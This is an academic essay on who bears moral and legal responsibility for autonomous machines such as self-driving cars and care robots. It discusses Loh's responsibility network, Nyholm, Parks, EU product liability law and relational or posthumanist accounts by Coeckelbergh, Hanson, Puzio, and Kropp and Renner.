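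Nyholm argues that unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it causes. This answers Matthias in cases where the user knows of the danger and could have left the device off. Nyholm accepts that real gaps could arise if people lost control of a machine and could no longer stop it.

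To locate the responsible humans, he asks five questions about a car that is driving itself:

- Under whose supervision and control is it?
- Who can start it, take over or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least broadly, how it works?

For the Cruise taxi, the answer to nearly every question is the company. For a privately owned car, the answers are split between the owner, who chooses the destination and may be able to take over, and the manufacturer, which determines the driving style and updates the software. Nyholm calls such cases very difficult and does not try to settle them. The owner and the manufacturer each work with the car but hardly with each other, so the adult in charge of a child is a doubtful model for either.

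Nyholm and Loh agree that the car is not responsible, and their approaches complement each other. Nyholm's questions help to identify the subject of responsibility, about which Loh offers little beyond the competences. But those questions all concern the car's behaviour, and it was people who made the false report. Loh's scheme easily covers the report because it separates what someone answers for from whom they answer to.

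Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, starts from the person in danger. Parks draws on the ethics of care, which understands morality as noticing and meeting the needs of people who depend on one another, to discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, but the software changed its classification of her. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was not paying enough attention. Parks concludes that no one was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond competently.

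This goes too far, since the safety driver was in the car for that purpose. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, whereas prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. The outcome illustrates a worry about the policy of always keeping a human in the loop. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe this policy as a practical answer to responsibility gaps, but one that can leave the human operator nearest to the machine with most of the blame for a system that other people designed.

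Parks is more convincing on what should happen before and after an accident. Cars should record what happened so that a human can explain it, apologise and initiate changes. Those affected should also be able to report whether the system meets their needs. Loh's scheme requires only that the addressee matter, and it includes no way for the addressee to be heard. Parks's proposal would add one, which is especially important for pedestrians, who never agreed to share the road with a test car.

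### Electronic persons and product liability

In 2018 Loh suggested in a footnote that German civil law may already contain a rudimentary responsibility network. Section 254 of the Civil Code divides damages according to fault. After an accident with a self-driving car, the victim can claim damages from the car's keeper. The keeper may then recover the money from the manufacturer, which may in turn recover it from the software company.

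The European Parliament had considered a more radical solution in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to examine whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run become "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. Loh wrote in 2019 that Parliament was still working on the idea. The Commission never proposed such a status, and Parliament abandoned the idea in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution on liability for AI that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

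Electronic personhood would have made the robot the subject of a legal responsibility without requiring it to have Loh's three competences. The law can do this because it can assign duties to almost anything. But a robot earns and owns nothing unless people arrange it, so the compensation would have come from a fund or insurance that humans paid for. Lawmakers can require such insurance without making the robot a person.

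The EU instead extended manufacturers' liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

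The directive changes the chain that Loh described. A victim can claim from the car's manufacturer and also directly from the maker of a defective software component that the manufacturer built into the car. If both are liable, each owes the victim the full amount, so the victim doesn't have to establish their shares. Whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The manufacturer also doesn't owe the victim less if a third party, such as a hit-and-run driver, contributed to the harm.

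The directive also covers machines that learn. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect caused by a software update under its control. But manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It is similar to Matthias's argument about unforeseeable behaviour but narrower, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the manufacturer knew.

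## Responsibility that arises between humans and machines (2019–2026)

Loh's German overview of 2017 and 2018 divided robot ethics into two fields, one on robots as moral agents and one on robots as moral patients. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* adds a third, which Loh calls "inclusive". This field covers the work of Donna Haraway, Lucy Suchman, Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who object to the older fields' premise that humans are the standard case of a moral agent and the measure for everything else.

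Loh connects this premise with essentialism, the practice of defining a kind of being by one or more properties. The early Greek thinker Alcmaeon, for instance, defined humans as the only creatures that understand as well as perceive. Racists and sexists have often used such definitions to argue that the people they excluded lacked some essential property. The definitions are also hard to apply, since people assume without proof that other people have free will but refuse to assume it of machines. Loh also finds it paternalistic that humans assign values and abilities to all other beings.

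Misuse of such definitions is a reason for caution but doesn't refute them. Opponents of slavery also appealed to properties that enslaved people shared with their owners, such as the ability to suffer. Loh asks only for critical awareness of the harm done by particular versions of essentialism and of the division into subjects and objects, and does not want to abolish either altogether.

### Two senses of "relational"

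The five-element analysis already treats responsibility as a relation, so Loh distinguishes two senses of "relational" to explain what the inclusive approaches add. Loh regards the broad sense as a matter of grammar. It also applies to theft, which requires a thief and something stolen. Responsibility is relational in the narrow sense if it exists only in the interaction between beings and no single being can have it as a property. Loh extends the narrow sense to autonomy and judgement, two of the competences that a subject needs on the earlier view.

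Suppose a nurse uses a robot to lift a patient. On the earlier view, she brings her judgement to the task and is responsible for her use of the robot. On the narrow view, the judgement takes shape only as the nurse, the patient and the robot interact.

Loh gives two reasons for the narrow sense. First, agents are never self-sufficient, because they are always involved with other people and things. Loh calls the self-sufficient agent an illusion, though perhaps one that society needs. Second, observers help to create what they observe. Responsibility arises in this process, and the whole arrangement of people and things bears it.

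Neither reason is enough to support the conclusion. An ability that comes from relationships can still belong to one person. For example, children learn to talk only because others talk to them, but each child can then talk. Similarly, a collision becomes a foul when the referee calls it, but one player still committed the foul.

Loh also softens the conclusion by allowing that individuals can still be responsible for their actions and that circumstances do not excuse everything. But anyone who judges what a person did must take the circumstances into account. Courts already do this when they consider mitigating circumstances, without having to deny that the responsibility is the defendant's. If the narrow sense requires no more than this in practice, it changes how we explain responsibility more than it changes the verdicts we reach.

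### Two killers and a car

Loh draws on the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson's *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009) to apply the narrow sense to machines. Hanson argues that if an action is possible only with the "collusion" of several human and nonhuman participants, the agent consists of all of them. He calls such an agent an extended agency and its responsibility joint, and he rejects the assumption that moral responsibility for an act lies with the individual who carried it out.

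In Hanson's example, two people intend to kill someone. One of them chases the victim onto the street, where a car runs the victim over. Without the car, the murder could not have happened in this way. Hanson holds that the two people and the car are responsible together, not that the car is morally responsible by itself.

This includes too much. The murder would also have been impossible without the road or the victim, and nobody would count the victim as part of the agent. The word "collusion" may be meant to exclude the victim, but the car colludes no more than the road does. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, reports Hanson's more modest point that a driver's accountability depends on whether the vehicle is a bicycle or a car. The earlier theory can easily accept this, because influence on what happens is one part of autonomy.

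Loh's own criticism is that Hanson requires every extended agency to include a human, since only humans have the will that intentions need. In Loh's view, he falls back on a property of individuals, as he had criticised others for doing. Hanson could reply that joint responsibility may require someone with a will and still belong to the whole group, just as a duet requires people who can sing but is sung by both of them together.

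Dropping the requirement would create a bigger problem for Loh than keeping it, because a storm that throws a branch onto a parked car might then count as an extended agency. Loh's minimal definition rules this out, since neither the storm nor the branch can answer for anything.

### Starting from the other

Loh developed the new view further with Coeckelbergh, then a colleague at the University of Vienna. Coeckelbergh and Loh begin with three limits of the five-element scheme:

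- Machines, algorithms and hybrid systems lack the competences of a subject, although people almost intuitively regard some of them, such as self-driving cars, as responsible.
- Sometimes another element is missing. People may know who is responsible and for what, but find no authority before which the subject must answer.
- The concept suits actions of moderate reach and does not fit climate change or financial markets run by algorithms.

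The missing authority is a weak argument against the scheme. If no court has jurisdiction over what a company does abroad, an analyst can use the scheme to identify exactly what is missing, and the remedy is to set up a court. The gap would be harder to notice if the scheme had no position for the authority.

Coeckelbergh and Loh reject two ways of repairing the scheme. The first is to remove, replace or redefine one of its five elements. They argue that exactly these five follow from the minimal definition, so it is inconsistent to accept the definition and alter the elements. The second is to change the list of competences, but they argue that there will always be cases in which a candidate lacks what the new list requires.

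The reply about the elements depends on Loh's doubtful claim that the definition fixes their number. The reply about competences shows only that some candidates will not qualify. That is acceptable, because a concept of responsibility has to exclude something, as Loh's excludes the sun.

Coeckelbergh and Loh keep the word "responsibility" but put answering to someone at its centre. Other philosophers also emphasise answering, such as the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that to be responsible is to be held responsible by someone within a social practice. Coeckelbergh and Loh think that such accounts still start from the agent, whereas they themselves start from the other person, as the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas did. For Levinas, the face of another person makes a demand that one cannot escape. This demand comes before any question about one's freedom or abilities, and before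 any reasoning about the conditions of responsibility. Coeckelbergh and Loh therefore keep the five elements but rank the addressee highest.

Loh takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that the other need not be human. Things cannot speak, so humans have to speak for them, as a biologist might for a river.

On this view, the responsible one is always "I", so people should respond themselves before they look for someone to blame. The addressee is whoever or whatever makes the appeal. Coeckelbergh and Loh argue only that machines can be among those to whom humans must answer, and are not sure that machines can be responsible in any sense.

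The answer "I am responsible" suits the minutes after an accident, when a passer-by should help the injured person without asking whose fault it was. It does not help a court decide who must pay for the treatment, and Matthias's responsibility gap concerns questions of this kind. The answer is also hard to combine with the narrow sense of responsibility from 2019. The relation comes first in both accounts, but in the 2019 account responsibility belongs to the whole arrangement of people and things, including the car, whereas for Levinas it falls on one person whom nobody can replace.

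### Is there still room for the responsibility network?

Coeckelbergh and Loh reject several repairs, including "network", "hybrid", "shared" and "distributed" responsibility. Loh had earlier proposed two similar ideas, a hybrid system of car and driver in 2017 and responsibility networks in 2019. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* presents the responsibility network and the narrow sense of responsibility in neighbouring sections, without choosing between them.

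The conflict is smaller than it appears. Coeckelbergh and Loh's argument from consistency applies to people who delete or redefine an element of responsibility. The network does neither, since each smaller responsibility in it still has all five elements. The remaining objection is that the network relies on competences.

The two approaches could deal with different stages of the same case. Suppose an elderly man falls at home and his care robot fails to send an alarm. A neighbour who hears him call owes him help, although she had nothing to do with the robot. Levinas describes her responsibility well. The network can then help establish who had to test the alarm, who had to maintain it and to which authority they must answer. Coeckelbergh and Loh leave room for this combination when they suggest that other models of responsibility may have to accompany the face-to-face encounter. But anyone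 who combines the approaches has to give up the claim that responsibility never belongs to a single being, because the neighbour and the engineer who skipped the test each have their own responsibility.

### Objections and replies

Critics accuse the inclusive approaches of blurring the concept of responsibility and the boundaries between species. Critical posthumanism, a school of thought that questions the special status of the human being and to which Loh's recent work belongs, has faced a similar charge. Loh answered it in a May 2021 conversation with the psychologist Ralph Sichler, published as Loh and Sichler (2022), *Das Humane oder Posthumane in der Psychologie?* ("The Human or Posthuman in Psychology?").

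Loh says critical posthumanists can still distinguish humans, animals, plants and machines, and calls the claim that they want to throw out all categories nonsense. But whoever draws such a boundary is responsible for its moral implications and may have to redraw it later. Loh concedes that the academic language of writers such as Haraway, Rosi Braidotti and Karen Barad doesn't help their cause and may strike some readers as arrogant.

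This reply works better for species than for responsibility. Loh accepts that one may ask when a concept has changed so much that it needs a new name, but does not say when that happens. The minimal definition suggests a limit: nothing is responsible unless it can answer for something. Hanson's extended agency would then be responsible only because two of its three members can speak for it.

Another objection is that there is no test for which things count as addressees, and that rocks, for example, do not demand anything. Coeckelbergh and Loh reply that people can and should discuss such cases, but only after the encounter, and that there may be no ethical encounter with a particular rock. They add that Levinas regarded categorising the other as the most unethical act.

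But people can misjudge these encounters. Puzio mentions owners who held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs and soldiers who risked their lives to protect military robots. Conversely, people have often looked at other people and felt no demand. To correct such mistakes in the later discussion, people need a standard, and the obvious candidates are properties such as the ability to suffer. People could help without first establishing these properties, but the properties would still settle disputed cases. Latour's representatives do not remove the problem, since a manufacturer and a user may both claim to speak for the same robot and make opposite demands.

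Coeckelbergh and Loh themselves admit that Levinas's account of a concrete encounter between people does not easily extend to global and collective problems. They leave open whether a face can show itself through technology and how humans and things would be represented worldwide. They set out to explore the approach, not to defend it, and they see these questions as opening up a research programme rather than undermining the approach. This is a fair reply for an exploratory paper, but they had criticised the five-element scheme for failing at the global scale, and their alternative has the same weakness. Loh's network is more useful for climate change because it at least divides the problem into parts.

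### Relational accounts since 2024

In 2024 the philosopher Anna Puzio argued that robot ethics was still not relational enough. On Puzio's reading, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh base moral consideration on how robots appear to people within a relationship, but still treat the relationship as an interaction between separate individuals. Puzio thinks human abilities and actions already involve nonhuman things. In robot-assisted surgery, for example, the robot makes new procedures possible and changes how the team communicates, so the operation is a "hybrid action", more than the sum of two contributions. Puzio also objects to basing ethics on appearances. A robot may appear differently to different people, whereas dignity protects every human life, however it appears.

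Puzio acknowledges that if a person is always bound up with other beings, as a radically relational view holds, it becomes unclear who makes decisions and who can be held accountable. *Not Ecological Enough* (2024), a commentary in the same journal, soon answered Puzio with a complaint of the same form.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) continue to derive moral consideration from relationships instead of fixed attributes. This mainly concerns moral patients, or addressees in Loh's scheme. The sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner are more concerned with who acts and who is responsible. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), they discuss a boy they call Noah, whose case they composed from observations in current research.

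Noah learned to wash his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic, and within two years the habit had become a compulsion. Years later, his therapists offer him a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. When his stress rises, it gently signals him so that he can use what he learned in therapy to resist the urge. Noah's washing is largely automatic, while the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it learns. Kropp and Renner therefore reject a simple division between free humans and determined machines. They speak of "co-agency" between Noah, the wristband and the therapists, and argue that responsibility arises within this network rather than in any single actor.

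Kropp and Renner also see a danger that therapists, technicians and families in such networks may each assume that someone else will take responsibility. To counter this, they propose seven guidelines on topics such as revisability, unintended consequences and human-centred design. Therapists must be able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data and to disregard the data when necessary. The device's models need constant checking, because skin conductance and heart rate can give contradictory signals. Accountability also requires attention to changes in infrastructure, such as moving patient data from a protected research server to a commercial cloud.

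These guidelines will help only if particular people carry them out. A clinic would have to assign people to check the models and monitor where the data go, and each would be answerable for a limited task. In practice, co-agency therefore results in something like Loh's network.

Kropp and Renner also keep a special role for humans, because people, not AI systems, authorise the introduction of AI. This resembles Hanson's appeal to the human will, but Loh could accept it more easily because authorising is something people do within an organisation, not an inner property. The role is also less permanent, since a clinic could allow one program to select and install others. A human would still have authorised the first program but might know little about the rest.

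### Loh's critical posthumanist ethics

Loh's more recent work places responsibility within a wider ethics. Loh (2022), in the lecture *On the Digital Transformation of Care*, describes how closely humans and technology are intertwined in medicine and care, where implants and prostheses fuse with the body to form a new entity and some people depend on technology to survive. At the time, Loh was writing a habilitation, a second major thesis, on an "Inclusive Ethics of Companionship". The H-BRS profile *Prof. Dr Toni Loh* gives the habilitation's working title as "Critical Posthumanist Ethics" and lists responsibility among Loh's research fields, both in technology and as a central value of social change. In 2025 Loh published *Feministische Technikphilosophie* ("Feminist Philosophy of Technology") under the name Toni Loh.

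Loh states the new view plainly in the Loh and Sichler conversation. Following Haraway, Loh takes the relationship to be the smallest unit of analysis and holds that individual beings do not exist before their relationships. An observer can pick out some of those involved as the ones who acted, but only in retrospect. Haraway writes "response-ability" with a hyphen to stress that responsibility is a practice. Loh also cites the feminist philosopher Sarah Hoagland, who replaces autonomy with an ability that nobody can have alone because it develops only in a community. Loh still thinks that people sometimes have to keep the idea of acting subjects in everyday life.

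Sichler offers Antigone as an example of someone who stands alone. In Sophocles's play, she defies her uncle Creon, the ruler of Thebes, by burying her brother, and dies as a result. Loh replies that, from a critical posthumanist perspective, a self-sufficient subject of this kind is an illusion. Antigone's relationships explain much of what she does, since she acts for her brother and by what she takes to be the law of the gods. But her sister Ismene has the same brother and gods, and refuses to help with the burial. When Ismene later asks to share the blame, Antigone won't let her, because Ismene did not take part.
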